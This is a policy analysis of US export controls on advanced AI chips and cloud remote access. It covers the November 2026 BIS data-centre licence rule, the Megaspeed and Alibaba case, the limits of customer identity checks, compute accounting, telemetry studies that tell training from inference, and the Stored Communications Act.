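An export licence normally concerns a shipment, but a data centre may change tenants many times during a chip's life, so the rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Japan, for example, imports chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Although the regulation is formally about chips, the licence requirement works much like a continuing duty for such operators to know their customers.

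Data centres that were already serving these companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. The deadline could be difficult to meet if many operators apply at once. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found BIS stretched thin by hardware controls alone. BIS will also be reading comments on the rule for much of this period.

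The provision reverses what BIS told data-centre operators in May. The guidance it issued then said that, "until further notice", it did not require bona fide operators to stop using their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Morrison Foerster also questions what the rule says about earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese and other embargoed companies remote access. It calls BIS's assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". Operators could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which said that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Wiley Rein says that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this kind of access. The firm thinks the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.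 If the earlier deployments were lawful, an operator can get a licence or drop the customer, but if they were not, it may face enforcement for what it has already done.

### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule applies by destination, regardless of who the tenants are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Even a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers cannot receive new chips until a licence is approved.

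Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption does not cover the end-use control. An American cloud company could fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of that capacity to a Chinese customer.

BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Konstantin Pilz, founder of a research initiative called the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Fortune that he expects smuggling networks to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

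### The exemption for recommender systems

Under the November rule, providers need to know who a customer is and how much computing power it can use, but they mostly don't have to judge what the customer is doing with it. The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows its users. BIS exempts these because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

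However, recommender systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, and some Chinese companies work on both. ByteDance built TikTok around recommendations and has also trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If it tells a data centre that 5,000 chips are for recommending videos, someone has to judge whether that is true. The exemption brings back the problem of verifying a customer's stated purpose, which a rule based only on chips and headquarters would avoid.

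### Are data centres inside the United States covered?

A company that buys chips in America and installs them in Virginia needs no licence under the rule, whoever rents the chips afterwards. The licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Legally, an export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. BIS's own wording is confusing here, since the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers" while the background section refers to data centres "wherever located".

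Other sources support this reading. Tan explains that sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports under BIS's authority, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. Rogelberg reports that the new rule does not cover American data centres, and cites an estimate that they supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia can therefore legally look for others in Texas. Tan had warned before the rule came out that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this.

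The proposed Remote Access Security Act would cover both by redefining exports to include remote access to computing power, ending the distinction BIS drew in 2009. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. In January 2026, the House passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22. Only the House had passed it when Tan wrote about it in May. In December, Rogelberg still described renting inside the United States as legal, so the bill had not closed that route.

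The act would give BIS the authority to write regulations, but it would not itself stop anyone from renting chips, and BIS could leave the authority unused. If BIS did write regulations, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. BIS could impose civil and criminal penalties on providers in the United States or abroad that failed to comply. Tan thought the authority would be useful even without regulations, because Washington could threaten to restrict cloud access when bargaining with Beijing.

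### What the government learns from a licence

BIS can learn a fair amount about companies from these licences. Under the January rule, it receives the names of intended remote users in eight places and knows which Chinese company will hold the chips and how many. Under the November rule, whether a data centre needs a licence depends on who its customer is, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and how much computing power the customer can use. BIS can hardly judge an application without those facts. BIS also learns who is buying advanced chips in the five additional countries, including American companies, whose transactions exporters must report.

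BIS learns much less about AI, because the November test does not depend on whether the customer is training a model, how many operations the training takes, what data it uses or what the finished model can do. BIS reviews applications case by case and may ask for more information, but it could grant or refuse a licence without knowing that any particular model exists. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have given BIS more information about AI, since its form included questions about the size and dates of a training run and the security of the model's weights.

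The information also comes only from those who apply. A French company could train a very large model in a French data centre without appearing in any of these records. A data centre that turns away its Chinese customers has no reason to apply either. This is a success for export control, because the customers have lost access to the chips, but BIS may not find out what they were doing or where they went next.

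Tan gives a related argument for leaving some access open. US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that rents from an American provider may be easier to watch than one that uses its own chips in China. Chinese companies probably know this, and Tan thinks it is the most likely reason they have preferred to rent in other countries. Tan considers it an open question how valuable the intelligence is and whether it outweighs the harm to security from supplying the computing power.

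## Do providers know who their customers are?

A licence application can only list the customers that the data centre knows about. Even the biggest customers can be hard to identify. Renting 10,000 chips takes more than a credit card and an email address, but the company that signs the contract may be several steps away from the team that trains the model, and a check can stop at any step before reaching that team.

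### From the account holder to the developer

A basic check of company documents and payment details establishes who holds the account, that the customer legally exists, where it is registered and that it can pay. This is enough to send a bill or start a lawsuit, but the provider doesn't learn what the company does or on whose behalf. Providers also have difficulty telling foreign customers from American ones. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the US president, asked officials and companies how to do this for its report *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). Nobody had an easy answer, and the committee concluded that companies can't make the distinction quickly and accurately in routine online sales.

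The provider can then ask who owns the customer, but it has to check the answer against company registers, some of which are closed to the public or out of date. In a 2025 rule, BIS warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", according to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data. The rule extended BIS's restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses in which they hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly, with the stakes of several blacklisted companies added together. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027.

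Tracing a company's owners upwards should lead to an ultimate parent, and the location of that parent's headquarters determines whether the November 2026 rule applies. But a company can also depend on a lender, or on a customer that pays for years of service in advance, and either may have a great deal of influence over it without being an owner.

If the customer is a reseller, the provider also needs to know who the end users are. NSTAC noted that resellers may hold more technical data on these users than the provider does, so the provider has to rely on the reseller's check. If that reseller sells to another reseller, the provider relies on two checks it didn't carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how layers of resellers help shield hackers from accountability. According to NSTAC, resellers account for a tiny percentage of cloud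 sales, and foreign resellers for even less. A regulator could therefore review foreign resellers one by one, although their share of the problem may be larger than their share of sales.

### The advisory committee's doubts

The White House asked NSTAC in December 2022 to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure. The committee concluded that the identity checks in Trump's 2021 order would be unlikely to reduce this abuse.

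Its main argument was that the checks would be least effective against the people they were meant to catch. The attackers who most worry investigators, such as those working for foreign governments, are also the most able to pass for Americans, and checking only foreigners gives them another reason to do so. Other attackers could move to uncooperative providers abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. Some experts who briefed the committee also expected the checks to increase demand for stolen identities, which would harm the victims of the theft.

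NSTAC had very little data. It received no rigorous studies of how policies meant to separate foreign from domestic abusers would work, and it found that the overall scale of the abuse was poorly documented. Some officials thought standardised customer records would make threats easier to monitor, but one admitted having no data on whether the requirement would be useful. The committee's conclusion is therefore a judgement by experienced people, many of them from an industry that would have to pay for the checks.

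The scheme also changed after NSTAC examined it. The order NSTAC assessed called for national identification numbers, which BIS left out of its 2024 proposal. NSTAC also objected that the abuser is often a customer of a foreign reseller, whom the checks might not reach, and BIS responded by requiring foreign resellers to run checks too. Neither change addresses the argument about skilled attackers. The trade association CCIA (2024) and ten other industry groups repeated this argument in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, citing NSTAC's final report. They wanted Commerce to give more weight to programmes that look for suspicious behaviour, since people planning an attack are unlikely to give their real names.

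Feldgoise and Dohmen, by contrast, thought the identity checks were worthwhile despite their limitations because they would help American providers spot potentially malicious customers. They advised BIS to keep working with providers to revise the requirements so that the checks actually verified identities without costing too much. They also wanted allied countries to adopt matching checks, since BIS has no authority over non-US providers.

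The disagreement is mostly about which attackers matter. Identity checks can stop or slow down careless ones even if government hackers get through, and it's reasonable to value that. It is less clear what either argument implies for AI developers, because an organisation training a very large model can't come and go as quickly as a hacker. It has to negotiate a contract for thousands of chips, which gives the provider plenty of time to ask questions. But an organisation with that much money can also afford good lawyers and a convincing corporate structure.

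### Chinese companies that rent openly

Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad is the best available test of whether providers know their customers, but most of it was legal until November 19, 2026, and much of it was openly known. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal in which Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, got access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance both trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved capacity in the region's data centres on five- to seven-year contracts.

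The Japanese provider would have learned nothing new about Tencent from an identity check. Such checks can make a difference only when a customer has a reason to hide its identity, and most of these customers had none.

The US government knew much less than the providers did. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that remote access could increase China's compute by at least 60% in 2026, assuming that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. That number comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which estimated a lower and an upper bound.

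For the upper bound, King began with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers left about 11 million. Further deductions brought the total to 9 million. This is the most that all customers together could rent, so Chinese use would equal it only if no one else rented any.

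The lower bound of 670,000 is the sum of Chinese rentals that journalists and other public sources have reported. It omits unreported deals, but could be too high if some reports were wrong or counted chips that a provider had promised but not yet installed. King thought the true figure was probably close to 670,000 if the reports were accurate, and cited a simulation by ChinaTalk's analysts that gave about 1 million. Even so, the upper bound is more than 13 times the lower one. As far as King knew, no provider had given the total to the public or the US government.

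The 60% figure also depends on how much compute China has without the rented chips. Adding 670,000 H100-equivalents is a 60% increase only if China starts with about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million from the needs of Chinese AI models, and ChinaTalk reached nearly the same total by counting chips from every source it could find. The rented chips would add about a quarter if that total excludes them, or about a third if it includes them.

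Smuggled chips may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of export controls, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is close to King's lower bound only by coincidence, because King was counting chips that stay in foreign data centres, usually under legal contracts. A cloud provider's customer checks can't find smuggled chips that are no longer in the data centre.

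The figure of 670,000 gives a rough idea of how much business the November rule puts at risk. It doesn't measure how often customer checks fail, since most of those customers had no need to deceive anyone. Now that large rentals need a licence, some of them have a reason to hide for the first time, so their past openness is weak evidence of how well checks will work against them.

### Megaspeed and the customer behind the customer

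The best-documented intermediary is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and supplies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It emerged in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware. By 2024 Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year.

The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the government confirmed in November 2026.

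Nvidia had run its own check, and its spokesman told The New York Times in October 2025 that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company headquartered outside China and had no Chinese shareholders (*Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, as copied by World Trade Scanner). Nvidia's staff had also visited the sites several times and found no evidence of missing chips. All of this could be true even though a Chinese company had set up Megaspeed, if the ownership changed before the check.

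But a check on Megaspeed's owners would have missed its connection to Alibaba. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) used corporate records to trace a June 2024 agreement in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the assets if the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations. The agreement gave Alibaba a financial interest in Megaspeed's equipment without making it a shareholder.

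Internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters obtained cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the US would not allow into China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement with Apex to supply computing power.

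The two entries work out at about $3.45 million a system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, the 440 in the second entry held around 32,000 chips, nearly 100 times the threshold in the November rule.

Megaspeed knew that Apex was its customer, and Apex's link to Alibaba wasn't hard to find, since Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases. Companies further up the supply chain would have had more trouble identifying Apex. A chip seller would have had to ask Megaspeed about its customers as well as its owners, and Megaspeed would have had to answer honestly. The November rule requires exporters to ask about those customers, and it would cover Apex because of its Chinese parent.

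Even then, the name Apex doesn't identify an AI developer. Alibaba builds its own models and sells cloud computing, so it could have used the chips itself or rented them to other companies. The documents don't show who the end users were or whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, and they contain no evidence that hardware reached China. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found Megaspeed had run chips for Alibaba, which had co-founded a laboratory with military ties. Alibaba called the report groundless.

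The US blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex on November 23, 2026, over concerns that they might divert equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing, and China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected the company over six months without finding violations. Renting the chips to a Chinese company from Southeast Asia was generally lawful at the time, so the case doesn't prove that anyone used them illegally. The case shows that the public can remain unsure who was using an intermediary's computers even after investigators have examined it for two years.

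### Have identity checks worked for banks?

Banks have been checking customers for decades, and their experience suggests that this kind of rule may not be worth the money. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimated that anti-money-laundering rules as a whole affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than 100 times as much as the authorities recover from criminals. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

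These numbers are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists. They also count only the money that governments recover, so they leave out schemes that criminals abandon because no bank will open an account, and convictions that bank records help to secure. Neither estimate separates identity checks from the rest of the system, such as monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones. The estimates are good evidence that the rules recover very little money at great expense, but weaker evidence that identifying customers is useless.

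NSTAC found no study that compared banks with cloud companies. Some of the financial experts it heard from thought their own identity checks were of limited use. Others pointed out that people open cloud accounts much faster than bank accounts, which leaves less time for a check. The committee also wanted more analysis before anyone extended the banks' system of suspicious activity reports to cloud companies, because nobody had told it what cloud activity would be suspicious enough to report.

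The comparison with banks is fairly close for the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign account. Like banks, providers would have had to check huge numbers of ordinary customers to find a few bad ones. Someone who rents a single H100 for a weekend at $2 an hour pays less than $100, so even half an hour of an investigator's time could cost more than the provider earns from the sale. Providers would have had to automate the checks, and automated checks are the kind a skilled attacker is most likely to pass.

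Very large customers are different. Suppose a thorough investigation that includes searching foreign company registers and interviewing the customer's managers costs $100,000. The table compares that amount with the cost of renting H100s at the same $2 an hour.

| Rental | Approximate bill | Investigation as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 760 chips for a year (about the November threshold) | $13 million | 0.75% |
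| 40,000 chips for 90 days (about 10^26 operations) | $173 million | 0.06% |

Cloud companies also have few customers of this size to investigate. A bank may have millions of account holders it has never met, while a cloud company's managers probably know everyone who rents 40,000 chips from them. The poor results of bank checks are therefore a much better argument against checking every cloud account than against investigating the largest customers.

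When there are few customers, each mistake is also more serious. A bank that misses one money launderer in a thousand has still caught the other 999, but a regulator looking for a handful of dangerous AI projects could fail by missing one. Megaspeed was about as large and conspicuous as a customer can be, and several organisations inspected it, but their findings still depended on what it was willing to tell them about its own customers.

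## What can providers see of a customer's work?

A provider can identify its customer correctly and still not know what the customer is building. Heim and colleagues argued that billing records and basic technical data, most of which providers already collect, can show how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference. Trade groups were much less optimistic in their responses to the 2024 proposal. BSA (2024), the software industry group, told the Commerce Department that providers don't have much of the information the department requested on its form. CCIA and ten other groups wrote that the AI reporting rule was not "practically implementable".

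The two sides contradict each other less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different information.

### Six kinds of information

| Information | What a provider normally has | What it normally lacks | Do the two sides disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Verified ownership; every place of use | Partly |
| **Chip-hours** | Number and type of chips; hours rented | How hard the chips worked, unless it measures this | No |
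| **Training or inference** | Size and length of the rental; often power and network data | A direct record of the type of job | Yes |
| **Training practices** | Type of chip | Training data, code, model design | No |
| **Security practices** | Its own building, hardware and network security | The customer's access rules and past incidents | No |
| **Capabilities** | Nothing direct | Test results, and often a finished model to test | No |

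Providers collect identity details for their own purposes, though Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify many of these details. BSA objects to the extra details in the proposal. A customer may use one account from dozens of places at once, so it has no single location to report. Checking who owns every corporate customer would also mean reading documents by hand in many languages.

Nobody disputes the billing record of chips and hours. Customers can hardly falsify it, which makes it the most dependable information a provider has.

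The proposal's question about training practices included the main type of AI chip, which the provider knows. The rest of the answer is in code and files that providers generally don't open. BSA says that contracts and some local laws forbid them from looking. Heim and colleagues accept this limit and say that, without seeing a customer's code or data, a provider can't currently tell which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular evaluation (a test of what the model can do).

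They suggest confidential computing as a possible way around this. A protected part of the chip runs the customer's program where the provider can't see it, and can issue a verifiable statement about what it ran. A developer could then prove that it had run an evaluation without handing over the model. In 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. The approach also depends on the customer's cooperation, and the same technology gives an uncooperative customer more privacy.

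The provider and the customer share responsibility for security. The provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and runs firewalls, so it can describe those protections. The customer decides which of its employees can open the model's weights, and the provider may never hear about a theft that began with an employee's password.

Neither side claims that a provider can see what a model is capable of. BSA objected to the 2024 definition of a covered model because providers typically have no information that would alert them to a use such as social engineering.

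A rule could require the provider to ask its customer for the missing answers. The government would then receive the customer's own account, and the provider could check only the parts that overlap with its records, such as the number of chips.

One factual disagreement remains. BSA wrote that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers use large amounts of compute for, but Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference.

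### How much compute did the customer use?

Heim and colleagues call the estimation of a customer's total computation "compute accounting". Its simplest form is the multiplication behind compute thresholds: chips, peak speed, time and utilisation (the fraction of peak speed reached). Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, and runs them at 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second:

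10,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The provider can get everything it needs to calculate a customer's total compute from the bill and the chip's specifications, except the utilisation. The total is proportional to utilisation, so if the provider knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, its highest estimate of the total will be three times its lowest.

| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Days needed to reach 10^26 |
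|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 579 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 289 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 193 |
| 100% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 116 |

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real training run achieves, these chips would not reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the provider could rule out a run of that size from the bill alone. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for adapting an existing large model. This customer would cross it at about 39% utilisation, and a provider could not tell from an invoice whether utilisation was 38% or 40%.

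The estimate also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which would raise the 90-day maximum to about 1.6 × 10^26. The bill doesn't show which kind of arithmetic the customer used, so the provider can't rule out a run above 10^26 from the bill alone.

Providers can narrow the range by taking measurements. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, although reading them may require the manufacturer's software. A chip's memory traffic and power consumption also give clues, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. The most familiar figure, "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's standard monitoring software, can mislead because it measures the share of time that the chip was busy. A chip can therefore show 100% while running well below its peak speed.

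Even an exact total of a customer's computation would not show how the customer used it. A customer could use 3 × 10^25 operations to train one large model, to train 30 models that each need at most a tenth of the threshold, or to answer questions for three months. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the total as an upper limit on the size of any single job. They also recommend recording the rate of computation, because a customer that does only part of its training with one provider may have a small total there but a very high rate.

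### Can a provider tell training from inference?

Workload classification means inferring from usage data or physical signals what kind of job a chip is running, without reading the customer's code or data. It is possible because training involves steps that inference doesn't. During inference, such as when a language model answers a question, the computer passes data forwards through the model's layers. During training, it also works backwards through them to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters.

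The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text therefore needs about three times as much computation as running inference on it. A provider can't apply this ratio directly, because it doesn't know how much text the customer is processing. It has to look for patterns that the repeated training steps leave in power, memory and network use. Very large runs should be easier to recognise, since they keep tens of thousands of linked chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet.

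In 2024 there was little evidence that classifying customers' jobs worked in practice. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that identified which of ten types of model a job used with 95% accuracy, on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. But they cautioned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more standardised software than real customers use. They also thought a 5% error rate might be far too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that classifying jobs from power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to evade detection.

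Researchers tested the idea much more directly in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari published their experiment in June. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing to a single chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, September). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, October). Kimpson then tested whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, November).

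| Study | Evidence | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June** | Measurement | Nine readings, taken once a second, on nine models of Nvidia GPU; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work; 3.06% false positives |
| **September** | Measurement | Current in the power cables of one H200; 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
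| **October** | Model | Simulated power use of a data centre, in five-minute periods | At least 96% of training detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, if nobody hides it |
| **November** | Measurement | 23.4 hours of current from one H200 | All 188 test periods of undeclared training detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

The June method is the most convenient for a cloud company. Rahman and Tajdari used Nvidia's standard monitoring interface to read measurements such as temperature, power and memory use, which barely slows the customer's work. Another recent method, which relied on more detailed counters, added at least 1,200% to the running time. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight GPU models, it scored above 99% on undisguised jobs run on a ninth. It needed that variety, since a classifier trained only on one consumer graphics card often had an error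 rate above 50% on data-centre chips.

The experiment was small compared with the jobs regulators care about. The runs averaged about five minutes of GPU time and used at most eight chips, whereas a leading developer may use tens of thousands of chips for months. A bigger job may well be easier to recognise, because its chips have to exchange data in regular patterns, but nobody has shown this with measurements from a frontier training run.

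The June results also depend on the readings being genuine. The readings come from software on the rented machine, and some customers control nearly all of that software. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the chip's power cables. A regulator using this method would need access to the building, probably continuously, but a provider that owns the data centre already has that access.

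They found that the parameter update is the clearest sign of training, because during it the chip mainly moves data to and from memory and draws less power. They also made classification slightly easier by ensuring that every training recording contained at least one complete update. The 17 language models were fairly small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters. More importantly, every recording came from the same chip, so the 97% accuracy may not carry over to other hardware.

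The October study addresses scale, but only in simulation. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the whole building's power consumption rises and falls about once a second. The simulated detector follows this rhythm even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they took their description of training from an earlier power-grid model and constructed the inference load themselves.

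They also assumed that one job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Many cloud data centres serve a mixture of customers, and a single meter for the building wouldn't show which of them was training. Any load other than training could also set off the detector if it had a similar rhythm.

Kimpson's November experiment comes closest to the verifier role that Heim and colleagues proposed. The monitor learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. It therefore needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left the stage where a model reads its prompts out of the recording, the monitor flagged all activity from that stage, even though every chatbot has to read prompts. A cloud customer that changes its software every week could set off alarms just as easily.

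One false alarm in 8.8 hours would also be a bigger problem for a cluster than for one chip. If each of 10,000 chips separately produced false alarms at that rate, the provider would get about 1,100 an hour. But a single alarm is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, and a real system would combine information from many chips.

Saleh (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, found that timing and memory delays can reveal patterns of use even when the monitor can trust neither the computer nor its chips. Deliberate disguise generally makes classification less accurate. The June and September classifiers still detected most disguised training, but detection rates fell to roughly 40–90% against the hardest disguises that were new to them.

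These results weaken BSA's claim, at least for customers who aren't hiding anything. It now looks like a competent provider could mostly tell training from inference on its own hardware. But BSA wrote about the "purposes" of large-scale computing, which covers much more. None of the four studies was designed to determine whether a customer was training a chatbot, a biology model or a recommender system. A provider would need to know this to apply the November rule's exemption for recommender systems.

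The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, which is inference, and then learns from the better ones, which is training. The June and September experiments focused on more conventional training and fine-tuning, so the classifiers' high accuracy there is weak evidence about how a classifier would label this mixture.

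### Rare jobs and false alarms

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when reportable jobs are rare. Suppose it misses 3% of reportable training runs and wrongly flags 3% of other jobs. The June classifier had almost the same false-positive rate, although it missed only about 1% of training. The table shows what would happen if ten jobs were reportable.

| | 10,000 jobs of all sizes | 100 large jobs |
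|---|---|---|
| Reportable runs | 10 | 10 |
| Other jobs | 9,990 | 90 |
| Reportable runs flagged, on average | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| False alarms | about 300 | about 3 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 3% | about 78% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. The difference comes from excluding small jobs first, which the provider can do with its billing records. Those records may therefore contribute more to a workable scheme than any improvement in machine learning. Heim and colleagues recommended much the same order. The provider would first find the customers with enough hardware for a very large run, then ask them what they were doing, and only then use a classifier to check their answers.

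Even the second column somewhat overstates how useful these classifiers are, because they detect training whether or not it is reportable. If 40 of the 90 other large jobs were training runs below the legal threshold, the classifier would correctly flag nearly all of them as training, and only about one flag in five would lead to a reportable run. To separate those runs from the rest, the provider would have to return to compute accounting, where utilisation is uncertain.

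Error rates also depend on how long the provider watches. The June figures apply to 30-second periods, and a 90-day job contains about 259,000 of them. If the provider flagged a customer the first time a period looked like training, and the errors were independent, an innocent customer would have a 95% chance of being flagged within 50 minutes. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive periods looked wrong. Such a rule removes many random errors, but it doesn't help with a scientific simulation that looks like training all the time.

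Providers and regulators may also want different levels of sensitivity. Rahman and Tajdari note that one can make their classifier more or less sensitive without retraining it. They expect a regulator to accept extra false alarms to catch every training run, and a provider to prefer fewer so that it doesn't flag legitimate customers.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Three extra phone calls to large customers would be a minor nuisance, but sending Commerce the names of 300 innocent customers would seriously breach their privacy and might be illegal.

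### Does the Stored Communications Act forbid the reports?

BSA, an industry group, argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, would bar providers from sending Commerce the AI reports that the 2024 proposal called for. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group that supported the proposal's general aim, said the reports would force providers to break the law. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* describes a direct conflict between the proposal and the Act, and an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes an apparent conflict in the text of the rule.

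The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* bars a company that offers remote computing to the public from knowingly giving a government body "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" unless an exception applies. The company may give the same record to a private business, as long as it doesn't include the contents of communications.

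The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* allows investigators to use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details, network addresses, times of use and types of service. They generally need a court order for other records, and stronger protections apply to the contents of communications.

BSA compared the proposed form with these categories. The identity fields closely match the subpoena list. BSA said the government would need a court order for the details of a training run, such as its size and dates, or a warrant if those details revealed the contents of communications. An estimate of operations based on a bill looks much more like an ordinary business record than the contents of a message. Whichever category applied, the proposal required providers to send the information automatically, without any of these legal steps.

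The exceptions that might rescue the proposal are limited.

| Exception | Would it allow automatic reports on AI training? |
|---|---|
| The customer consents | Yes, if the consent is valid |
| An agency uses a subpoena authorised by statute | Only for basic customer details, and the agency has to issue the subpoena |
| A court orders disclosure | No; the government must show that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation |
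| A court issues a warrant | No; this is a tool for particular criminal cases |
| The provider believes there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Not for routine reports |
| Disclosure is necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's rights or property | No, since a provider can rent out chips without reporting the customer |

The other exceptions cover matters unrelated to ordinary AI training, such as child exploitation, telemarketing fraud and requests from certain foreign governments.

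BSA's argument is weakest on consent. BSA acknowledged the exception for customer consent but didn't consider whether a provider could make consent a condition of service. Anyone renting 10,000 chips will negotiate a contract, and the provider could add a clause that permits reports to Commerce. A developer could refuse and rent from another provider. If the government forced every provider to insist on the clause, a court might doubt that the customer had really agreed.

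A subpoena, like the attorney general's requests under SB 1047, would mostly help with developers the government already knew about. The "types of service" on the subpoena list might reveal roughly what hardware a customer rented, but the list doesn't include the number of operations or the customer's plans for protecting its model's weights.

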